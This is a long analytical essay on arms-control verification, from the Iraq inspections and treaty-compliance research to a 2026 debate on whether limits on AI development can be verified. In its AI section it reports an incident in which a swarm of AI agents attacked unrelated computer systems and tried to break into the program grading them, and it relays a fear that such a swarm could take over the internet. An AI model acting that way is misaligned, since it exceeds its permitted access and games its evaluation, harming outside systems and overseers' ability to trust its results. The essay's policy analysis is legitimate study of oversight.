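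Cheney said inspectors "would provide no assurance whatsoever of [Saddam Hussein's] compliance with U.N. resolutions", and he saw a great danger of "false comfort" (White House, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention*, 2002). He recalled that in 1995 the inspectors had been about to declare the chemical and missile programmes shut down when Kamel defected, and concluded that "we often learned more as the result of defections". He also recalled that before the Gulf War, when he was defence secretary, analysts had told him Iraq was at least five and perhaps ten years from a nuclear weapon. After the war, it turned out that Iraq might have been within a year of one.

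Most of this history was accurate, and it gave Cheney good reason to doubt a clean report from inspectors. But he left out the growth medium and Iraq's admission of 1 July, which came more than five weeks before Kamel fled. He also named Kamel as a source for the claim that Saddam had resumed his nuclear programme. Kamel had told UN officials in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. He was killed in early 1996, so he could not have known what Iraq did after the inspectors left.

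Cheney went on to say there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If Iraq could hide weapons from inspectors inside the country, analysts in Washington needed a better source, and they did not have one. Charles Duelfer, who led the later American search, said the analysts had lacked "ground truth" and had few sources inside Iraq, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004).

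### Nearly a thousand inspections

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to comply, and inspections resumed on the 27th. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA. By 17 March 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA 237 at 148 sites, a combined average of almost nine inspections a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. In a February report, UNMOVIC (2003) said that Iraq had nearly always provided prompt access, and that inspectors had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going.

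The most important violation UNMOVIC found was the Al Samoud 2, a missile that Iraq had declared but that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres. Inspectors supervised the destruction of 72 of these missiles before they had to leave. They also found 231 illegal missile engines and 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons, but no stockpile of chemical or biological weapons. Intelligence agencies had reported weapons factories on trucks and underground. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) told the Security Council on 7 March that inspectors had searched for both, in some places with ground-penetrating radar, and found neither.

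The nuclear inspectors could be more definite. ElBaradei reported the same day, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that three months of intrusive inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. His teams had investigated Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which some officials thought were meant for enriching uranium, and found no sign that they were for anything but rockets. Documents that supposedly recorded Niger's sale of uranium to Iraq were forgeries. A State Department official told VOA that the forgeries did not undercut the wider American case. The official was right in the narrow sense that a forged contract doesn't prove Iraq never looked for uranium, but the discovery removed one of the few specific claims that anyone could check.

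Inspectors also had some evidence that their methods worked. In December they took samples from Iraq's main rivers to look for traces of nuclear work. The tests were sensitive enough to detect radioactive substances from permitted medical treatment, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003).

The inspections still had gaps. UNMOVIC asked to interview 54 Iraqi scientists in private, but only 14 agreed, and nobody could be sure they spoke freely. The IAEA had not finished its assessment when the inspections stopped. Both agencies also wanted better leads from governments that claimed to know more than the inspectors did. Blix told the Council that he would prefer "twice the amount of high quality information about sites to inspect" to twice the number of inspectors.

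### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion began on 19 March, the Pentagon and the CIA set up the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. Unlike any UN team, it worked in a country under American occupation and could question captured officials. Salon (2004) reported that it had 1,200 inspectors and searched for 15 months. Its failure to find a stockpile is strong evidence that there was none, because it worked for a government that badly wanted to find weapons.

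According to the *Iraq Survey Group Final Report* (2004), Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and there was no credible sign that it had made any since. The searchers found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. In *US 'Almost All Wrong' on Weapons*, Priest and Pincus (2004) quoted Duelfer as saying that Iraq's ability to build nuclear weapons had "progressively decayed" after 1991. President Bush accepted that the weapons had not been there.

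Some of the findings supported the sceptics. According to the Acronym Institute, Duelfer's predecessor, David Kay, reported in October 2003 a secret network of laboratories with equipment suitable for chemical and biological weapons research. Duelfer concluded that Saddam had wanted to restore his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The evidence for this was thinner than the evidence that Iraq had no stockpiles. Salon reported that it consisted mainly of Saddam's cryptic remarks and his aides' interpretations of them, and that there seemed to be no concrete plans.

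Even the Survey Group could not prove that nothing was left. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told senators he judged that no hidden stocks existed, but could not answer every question definitively.

### Proving a negative

Iraq had created much of this problem itself. The Security Council had ordered it to destroy its weapons under international supervision, but in the summer of 1991 it destroyed many of them in secret and then lied about the quantities. When inspectors asked for proof, Iraq could not or would not supply it. UNMOVIC inherited long lists of bombs, chemicals and growth medium that Iraq had possessed and had not accounted for.

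Many officials and commentators read these lists as inventories of hidden weapons. When inspectors visited a site and found nothing, they took this as evidence of how well Iraq had hidden the weapons. Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary again, said in June 2002 that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". ElBaradei complained in his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, that critics offered circumstantial "what-ifs" as proof.

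Rumsfeld's saying is true only of a search that would probably have missed the weapons anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official puts the chance of hidden weapons at 80 per cent, and that a round of inspections would find them half the time if they existed. If the first round finds nothing, the official should lower the estimate to about 67 per cent, and after a second, independent round also finds nothing, to 50 per cent. An official who believes that Iraq can hide anything from anyone will stay at 80 per cent however many searches fail, but no official should become more certain that the weapons exist because a search found nothing.

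The growth medium may have encouraged the mistake, because in 1995 a gap in the accounts had pointed to a secret programme. That gap was evidence that Iraq had once produced biological agents, but in 2002 people used similar gaps as evidence that Iraq still had weapons, which does not follow if it had destroyed them without keeping good records. Blix told the Security Council in June 2003 that it was "not justified" to conclude that something exists only because it is unaccounted for (UN Security Council, *4768th meeting*, 2003). He also insisted that it had been Iraq's job to produce either the items or convincing evidence that they were gone, and that without this nobody could have confidence in its disarmament.

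UNMOVIC had said it would accept documents, testimony from people who had taken part, or physical remains as evidence. For example, Iraq said it had destroyed 157 bombs built for biological agents and buried them at one site. UNSCOM and later Iraq, with UNMOVIC observing, excavated and accounted for 128. Finding the other 29 would have confirmed Iraq's account of the destruction, but Blix pointed out that inspectors would also need production records or truthful witnesses to establish how many bombs Iraq had made. The inspectors had barely begun to interview the people who had carried out the destruction when they had to leave. On 7 March, Blix had estimated that resolving the main issues would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

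Disarmament is much easier to verify when a government wants to be believed, as South Africa did. In 1993 it announced that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, recounts that it invited the IAEA to visit every site connected with the programme. Saddam had less reason to be so open. The Survey Group concluded that he also wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons.

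No inspection could have ruled out a small stock of chemical or biological agents in Iraq. ElBaradei claimed only that intrusive inspectors could judge whether a country had a nuclear weapons programme, even without its full cooperation, as reported in UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*. His agency judged Iraq correctly, though nuclear programmes are large and leave more traces than biological ones. Cheney's claim that inspectors could provide "no assurance whatsoever" was therefore overstated. The inspectors gave considerable assurance about nuclear weapons and some about large chemical and biological stocks, and they were more accurate than Cheney on both.

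### Access under threat of war

Sceptics could reply that the inspections of 2003 worked only because an American army was gathering on Iraq's border. Blix said that the prompt access "may well be due to the strong outside pressure". In the Council's debate that day, some speakers argued that Iraq had taken its recent steps only because of the imminent threat of force, according to a UN summary. The United States could not keep an invasion force in the region indefinitely, and sanctions were unpopular and increasingly evaded.

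Iraq's past behaviour supports this argument. In summer 1995 it threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August, and it dropped the deadline only after Kamel's defection. Later it kept inspectors out for almost four years. After the Survey Group reported, Bush made much the same point in *Remarks on the Report on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), saying that Saddam had meant to restart his programmes "once the world looked away".

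This argument about enforcement is stronger than the claim that inspectors could not find anything. The Security Council had planned for the danger that Iraq would rearm by requiring monitoring to continue after disarmament, and Blix expected the inspectors' presence to deter new programmes. But that would have worked only as long as governments were willing to punish Iraq for expelling inspectors. The invasion ended the inspections after less than four months, so nobody knows how long Iraq would have continued to admit them.

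## Why judgements of verifiability differ: findings from political research

Before the Iraq war, Dick Cheney and Mohamed ElBaradei had the same history of inspections to draw on, but Cheney concluded that inspectors could give no assurance of compliance and ElBaradei that they could tell whether a country had a nuclear weapons programme. Experts had disagreed in much the same way over nuclear tests and chemical weapons, so a lack of data cannot fully explain why judgements differ. Political researchers have looked for other explanations in domestic politics, the secrets that inspections expose and doubts about what happens to a country caught cheating.

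### Verification as domestic politics

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that governments agreed on verification when the key players at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought workable checks would not cost too much. When governments failed to agree, part of the difficulty was real, because states have no authority above them to judge who is complying, and the adversarial methods the superpowers preferred gave each side opportunities to cheat or spy. But opponents of a treaty also made these difficulties worse in order to block it.

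Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argued that how much verification a person demands depends on beliefs that no measurement can settle, such as whether nuclear superiority is useful. In the early 1960s, the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin thought the main danger was weapons that gave an advantage to whoever struck first, so they and their colleagues could accept monitoring that caught only militarily significant violations. Reagan's officials thought the main danger was the Soviet leadership itself, so they wanted more verification. Replacing one group with the other raised the standard for verification without any new information about Soviet missiles.

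Christopher Ford, a sceptic who has worked on arms control at the State Department, gave a similar explanation in an exchange published as *Wellen and Ford*. He argued that conservatives worry more about verification because they have less trust in an adversary's good faith and doubt that a state will obey a treaty just because it is the law. He also said that if Americans did trust the other side, they would hardly need arms control.

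The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so doubters need only one-third plus one of the senators to stop it, which van der Vink and Paine call a "minority veto". In the late 1970s, supporters of a complete test ban feared this veto so much that they preferred not to put the 150-kiloton treaty to a vote, in case opponents attached conditions that would obstruct a complete ban. Supporters of a treaty often try to win votes by presenting it as a purely technical matter. Gallagher thinks this tends to backfire, because it lets opponents disguise political objections as technical claims that nobody can disprove.

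Gallagher's account fits the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit well, since Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote that some of his colleagues valued the cable method for its limitations. It does a poor job of explaining the British position on biological weapons, because Fred Mulley called verification impossible while proposing a ban himself, so he was not exaggerating the problem to block the treaty. Disputes within the United States also do not explain why scientists divided by nation in 1959.

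### When proof of compliance helps an enemy

States seldom agree to spend less on arms, even though arms races are expensive and the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors see more than they came to check, and an enemy could use what the inspectors learn. They argue that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain the rarity of agreements, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side look.

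Their model has two states. One could secretly build new weapons, and the other wants to prevent this. Without an agreement, the first state arms, and the second puts up with it, arms in return or goes to war. An agreement would save both of them these costs, but the first state will keep it only if cheating is likely enough to be noticed. For an agreement without inspectors, and leaving out a discount for future gains and losses, the condition is:

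- (λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' combined savings from the agreement, which is also the most the second state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the new weapons would gain the cheater, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of building them. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

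If satellites and spies make τ high enough, the two states don't need inspectors. If not, the first state has to open up, which raises τ but also reveals where its defences are weak. If it reveals too much, the second state gains more by attacking, or by using the information in an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the first state can be open enough to deter cheating without endangering itself.

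To illustrate with invented numbers, let λ be 0.2, S 10, G 40 and k 2. The right side is then 6 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so τ must be at least 0.5. Suppose satellites alone give a τ of 0.3, and the second state will attack if inspections give it an advantage worth more than 4. If every extra 0.1 of detection exposes secrets worth 1, inspections can safely raise τ to 0.7, and any level from 0.5 to 0.7 will support an agreement. If every extra 0.1 exposes secrets worth 3, inspections would provoke an attack once τ passed about 0.43, which is too low to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible with these satellites. Better satellites could make one possible by raising τ to 0.5 without inspectors.

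If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states in the model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

They tested the model on three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards, but did not limit armies or air forces, because those limits would have required inspections. The British Admiralty opposed such inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the first SALT agreements succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, American officials found a sensor that could recognise a banned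 missile leaving a factory without revealing details of permitted ones.

The third case is Iraq, where Coe and Vaynman rely on research by Gregory Koblentz. The organisation that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him and would have learned how to reach him from inspections of the organisation or the palaces. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether inspections threatened the regime. Koblentz found no evidence for the common belief, shared by the Iraq Survey Group, that Saddam obstructed inspectors to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq had banned weapons.

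The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq obstructed inspections, but weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that the war would have been avoided if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam. In early 2003 Iraq gave inspectors prompt access almost everywhere, and the United States still invaded. Coe and Vaynman also credit the discovery of most of the biological programme to Hussein Kamel's defection, although inspectors had worked out months before he left that the programme existed.

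Their account of the missile talks has a similar weakness. They say that the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the early 1980s and that negotiators later replaced these demands with something safer. But Washington dropped the demands only in August 1987, once Moscow seemed likely to accept them. This timing supports their view that officials feared exposure, but suggests that many officials had not weighed the danger until it became real. It is also hard to judge how severe the trade-off was without looking at whether the states reached an agreement, which is what the model is supposed to explain.

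Coe and Vaynman argue that the domestic politics of arms control is difficult "only because" openness is usually dangerous. The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit is evidence against this. Distant seismic stations exposed few Soviet secrets, yet ratification came 14 years after the limit took effect, and American agencies quarrelled among themselves over a single correction. Coe and Vaynman's model cannot easily account for such a quarrel because both states in it know how good the monitoring is. Its basic version also has no false alarms. They say that a few would not change the results, but that many would make agreements harder to sustain.

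The two explanations can also work together. In *Proving the Negative*, an article mainly about AI, Daley (2026) describes a cycle in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubts, and domestic opponents use those doubts to demand more access. Daley's example is the 1963 bargaining over the number of inspections per year.

### "After detection—what?"

Two experts can agree on the chance of detecting a violation and still disagree about whether a treaty is safe, because they expect different things to happen after detection. Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND study, that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He presented the argument to a wider public in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. He later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament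 Agency.

According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short", and thought that economic and political sanctions would need military measures behind them. He called a military response "restorative" if it only brought back the situation that would have existed without the treaty. Such a response is a weak deterrent, because a cheat ends up no worse off than before if caught and gains if not. Iklé therefore wanted victims to be ready to go further, spending more on defence and accepting a more intense arms race, but he doubted that democracies would do so.

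American officials were still discussing the problem two decades later. In October 1983 Clark sent President Reagan a White House memorandum, *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (Clark, 1983), with an article in which Senator Malcolm Wallop asked, in effect, "So what?" about Soviet violations. That year American intelligence had found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Heritage Foundation cited the long American debate about how to respond as proof that detection does not guarantee a firm reaction. But the United States kept protesting, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, from the American policy institute NIPP, treats Krasnoyarsk as one of four test cases for Iklé's question, along with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles,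 Iraq and North Korea.

Roberts found that the question had become harder by 2001 because most new treaties had many members. A violation may threaten only the cheat's neighbours. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. Allies had also become wary of American evidence, partly because of the "yellow rain" charges, though Roberts suspected that some of them found it easier to dispute evidence than to act on it.

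Iklé's argument fits Syria, where inspectors exposed a false declaration and nobody could make Assad correct it. It also fits the end of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because the American withdrawal in 2019 was a restorative measure in Iklé's sense: it left Russia free to build what it would have built without a treaty. But Iklé's question helps little with yellow rain or the 150-kiloton limit, where the accusers had probably not detected a violation.

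### Counting and scoring treaties

Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament in Uppsala have looked for patterns across many treaties. Two short studies came from an event in April 2026 where about 60 professionals, younger researchers and graduate students worked with the centre's databases for two days, so the results are preliminary.

One study sorted 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. An independent body can check compliance at the top level, states report on themselves at the second, and members can only raise concerns at the third. The fourth level, with no oversight, was the largest, at nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. Wan and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which, New START, expired in February 2026. Wan and colleagues attribute the decline to politics,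 and the timing supports this explanation, because monitoring technology did not get worse after 2000. SIPRI had warned in 1985 that political progress, unlike technical progress, can reverse "almost overnight".

The categories are rough. Wan and colleagues list the SALT agreements among the achievements of independent inspection, but SALT relied on each side's own satellites, and Americans and Soviets inspected each other's missiles under the 1987 treaty. The count also gives a minor regional accord the same weight as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An agreement may lack oversight because nobody could devise any, because one party refused it, or because officials saw no need for it, as with the Moscow Treaty of 2002.

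Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, asked whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for "verification intensity", using six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
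- provisions for national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The first two features each had a weight of 2. Automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life each had a weight of 1.5, and the remaining two had lower weights. On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher than those on low-risk weapons.

| Agreement | Score | Main means of checking |
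|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.7 | The two parties inspect each other |
| New START (2010) | 56.8 | The two parties inspect each other |
| Intermediate-range missiles (1987) | 53.7 | The two parties inspect each other |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.8 | International inspectors |
| Open Skies (1992) | 36.5 | Observation flights |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.8 | No inspectors |
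| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.4 | Members may inspect each other's stations |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | 13.8 | Observation and consultation |

Danger therefore explains only part of the difference. Wan, Miars and colleagues think that politics explains the exceptions, and that Washington and Moscow got strong verification because both had the same incentive and ability to demand it. This explanation fits the low score of the Biological Weapons Convention and the high score of Open Skies, a treaty that mostly built confidence and limited no weapons.

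The scores are weak evidence, however. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and users of their online tool can change the ranking by choosing others. The researchers give no margin of error for the 14-point gap and do not explain how they decided which weapons were high-risk. The Antarctic Treaty, which lets members inspect each other's stations, oddly scores lower than a treaty with no inspectors. The scores also reflect what a treaty provides for rather than how governments use it. A right to demand challenge inspections raises a treaty's score even if nobody has ever used that right, as is the case with the chemical weapons treaty.

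### Agreements that never came about

Both studies cover only agreements that governments concluded. If governments mostly sign what they think they can check, these agreements will make verification look more reliable than it would be for the limits they rejected. In an invented example, governments consider 20 possible limits, adopt the ten easiest to check and find that verification works for nine. The 90 per cent success rate is almost no evidence of how well verification would work for the other ten. The same caution applies to Baker's finding of no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems.

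Coe and Vaynman's work partly corrects for this because they also studied negotiations that failed, such as the interwar talks on armies and air forces. But a failed negotiation does not prove that the limit was impossible to check. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor an underground test ban as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, but governments did not sign one until 1996. Some of the missing treaties would have been hard to verify, while others failed for political reasons, and leaving out the second kind makes verification look less capable than it was.

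The literature is biased, because many of the people who wrote it took part in the disputes they describe. Gallagher directed the Clinton administration's task force on the test ban treaty, according to the University of Maryland (2025), so she was judging the motives of people she had worked against. Sykes, Evernden and Paine were on the same side. Their studies may favour the optimists, just as the Heritage Foundation's papers and testimony from the weapons laboratories may favour the sceptics. In the 1980s, SIPRI complained about both enthusiasts who boasted that satellites could read car number plates and "professional fear-mongers" who invented bizarre ways to cheat.

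Money and favours can also affect what senators hear. *Ratification Premium*, an article on treaties in the US Senate, points out that earlier research had ignored side payments meant to influence the signals that experts send to other legislators. If a president can win over a respected sceptic by promising more spending on weapons that a treaty does not cover, the sceptic's approval is weaker evidence that the treaty can be verified.

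The most useful testimony in these disputes came from witnesses who spoke against their own interests, such as Hans Bethe on muffled explosions and the Livermore weapons laboratory on Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit.

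## The present claim that AI development cannot be verified

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies also seemed to speak against their own interests when they asked for AI development to slow down. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) dates the start of the debate to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon, who had also worked at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

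Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

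He wanted every leading company to admit outside evaluators and give them much the same access as employees. He called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Their governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

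Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. A slowdown can benefit a company that is ahead, so Amodei's essay is weaker evidence than Hans Bethe's defence of the theory of muffled explosions, because Bethe's defence hurt the test ban he wanted.

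Washington and Beijing both rejected the idea within days. The objections reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) had little to do with verification. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering". In 1958, by contrast, both superpowers were willing to discuss a test ban before they argued over how to verify one.

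On 29 September six companies (Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for strong internal controls and work with outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November. He also credited the White House with steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

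### What experts said about checking a limit

Several experts addressed verification directly in 2025 and 2026, and they were more guarded than Donald Rumsfeld had been about chemical weapons or Dick Cheney about Iraq. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, wrote on 15 September 2026 that "Perfect verification is impossible" (Wagman 2026, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*). She still wanted the United States and China to agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige both to slow down, and to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that keeping the agreement would be in both countries' interest. This is close to "adequate" verification, the American standard of the 1970s. She also saw a gap in Amodei's plan, because evaluators inside American companies cannot tell Washington what is happening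 in Chinese ones.

The same day, two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the plan in a question-and-answer article, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Scott Singer said that "the science of verification is nascent" and that nobody yet knew what was technically possible. He also cited a statement in which nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace the automation of AI research. Anton Leicht said that the industry had not even agreed on what slower development would mean. It could mean limiting what models can do, the use of computing power, or how companies divide their resources between running current models and building new ones.

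In August, before the calls for a slowdown, Mark Daley of Western University in Canada wrote, "We will not prove the negative". He meant that no system could show for certain that a country was doing nothing forbidden, and that negotiators should aim to detect serious cheating early enough to respond.

Harack, Trager and colleagues make the claim most bluntly in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from an Oxford University group, which calls agreements to regulate AI "largely unverifiable today". They also expect a few years of hard work to change that for AI that runs in data centres. Their claim, like Singer's, is about the weakness of present instruments. Such claims may be right when made and still go out of date, as the American doubts about small earthquakes did in the 1960s.

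### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a quantity that companies could limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that he wanted the whole industry to use perplexity as a shared yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word or piece of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then:

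- loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n
- perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely continuations. A better model that gives each piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit would set a floor that companies promise not to go below until they can show that they understand and can monitor what they have already built.

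Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They wanted companies to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

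Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve, offered to work on shared measures and called the loss "an excellent research tool". But he thought that, as the basis for a limit, it had drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI would need to mitigate. He stressed that it does not depend on the later part of training. Companies first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Two models with the same perplexity may therefore differ widely in what they can do. A limit that covers only pretraining might also lead companies to do more reinforcement learning.

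In the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, American officials and their critics disagreed about how to estimate yield from seismic waves, but both sides accepted that yield was the right thing to limit. It is unclear whether perplexity is the right thing to limit in AI, because even if inspectors could measure it exactly, a company might stay within the limit and still build a dangerous model. Kaplan works for a competitor of the company that proposed the measure, but he released comparable data and did not reject the idea of limits.

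Perplexity figures are also declarations, because each company measures its own models. The same is true of the three measures Anthropic had proposed in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. That would help with American companies that admit evaluators, but it would not settle Wagman's question about China.

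### Copied files, cheaper training and shared data centres

A trained AI model is a computer file, and someone can copy it without producing a physical sign such as a ground wave or a new building. The claim that physical conditions would hide a violation is therefore strong for a finished model. It is much weaker for training a large model, which takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity and cooling. Harack and colleagues concentrate on the chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. The chips and the processing time they provide are known as compute.

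Germ weapons are the closest precedent, since a small sample can grow into a large stock. There too, a large programme is much easier to expose than a hidden sample. The possibility of copying an AI model mainly affects how soon monitors have to notice a violation. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

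A second reason for doubt is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a dangerous model takes 1,000 units of compute today and that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, training an equally capable model would take about 37 units. A limit of 1,000 units would then permit it, and a monitoring system that could detect only larger training runs would miss it.

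The doubt about cheaper training is an unusual version of the claim that the instruments are too weak, because the smallest violation that matters gets smaller over time. A verification system that works today may therefore stop working without anyone tampering with it. SIPRI wrote in the 1980s that a technical problem once solved is never unsolved, and this was roughly true for nuclear tests. Seismometers improved every decade, while a one-kiloton explosion in the same rock kept producing the same waves. Tenobrus, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers perplexity to a plain limit on compute because gains in efficiency seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration. But neither measure covers the abilities a finished model gains from spending more time on an answer, and Daley expects these to eventually make training compute a poor guide.

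Civilian and military uses of AI also look alike. Daley borrows a comparison from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe: a missile silo stands in one place and has one purpose, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for weapons. He puts AI somewhere in between. A large data centre is easy to recognise, but the same chips may serve shoppers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

In the terms of the earlier disputes, monitors can detect the activity but have trouble identifying it, so this claim too is mostly about weak instruments. How much that weakness matters depends on the wording of the agreement. A rule covering every large training run would not require inspectors to tell military runs from civilian ones, just as a complete ban on intermediate-range missiles meant inspectors did not have to tell permitted missiles from extra ones. A rule against only military uses would require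 that distinction and be far harder to check.

### Secrets, speed and refusal

Daley makes the most detailed case for the fourth of the five kinds of claim, that inspection exposes secrets. To judge whether a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The monitor could also learn from this how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do work for the security services, and how a company organises its most valuable process.

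Chemical inspectors have long dealt with a similar problem through managed access, which lets a host cover equipment and papers unrelated to the inspection. AI monitoring adds a difficulty because it would produce records that the other side can keep. Daley warns that a government has to consider what a rival may infer from those records years later, with better AI. He therefore wants monitoring that reveals only whether a country is complying and lets that country check what information has left its territory. Recent research has reduced leaks of other information in six narrowly defined tasks. Daley says it "remains conjecture" whether the same can be done for leading data centres against a hostile government.

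Some people fear that AI will advance faster than violations can be detected. This is a version of the claim that even one missed violation would be intolerable, because it assumes that a cheater could gain a decisive lead before anyone reacted. Going by Amodei's 6 to 12 months, there might be little time to react. In the missile case, at least five years passed between Washington's public accusation and the end of the treaty, and the Russian missile did not overturn the military balance in that time. If a lead of a few months in AI were just as harmless, occasional late detection would be acceptable. Nobody knows whether such a lead would be harmless, and better sensors could not answer that question.

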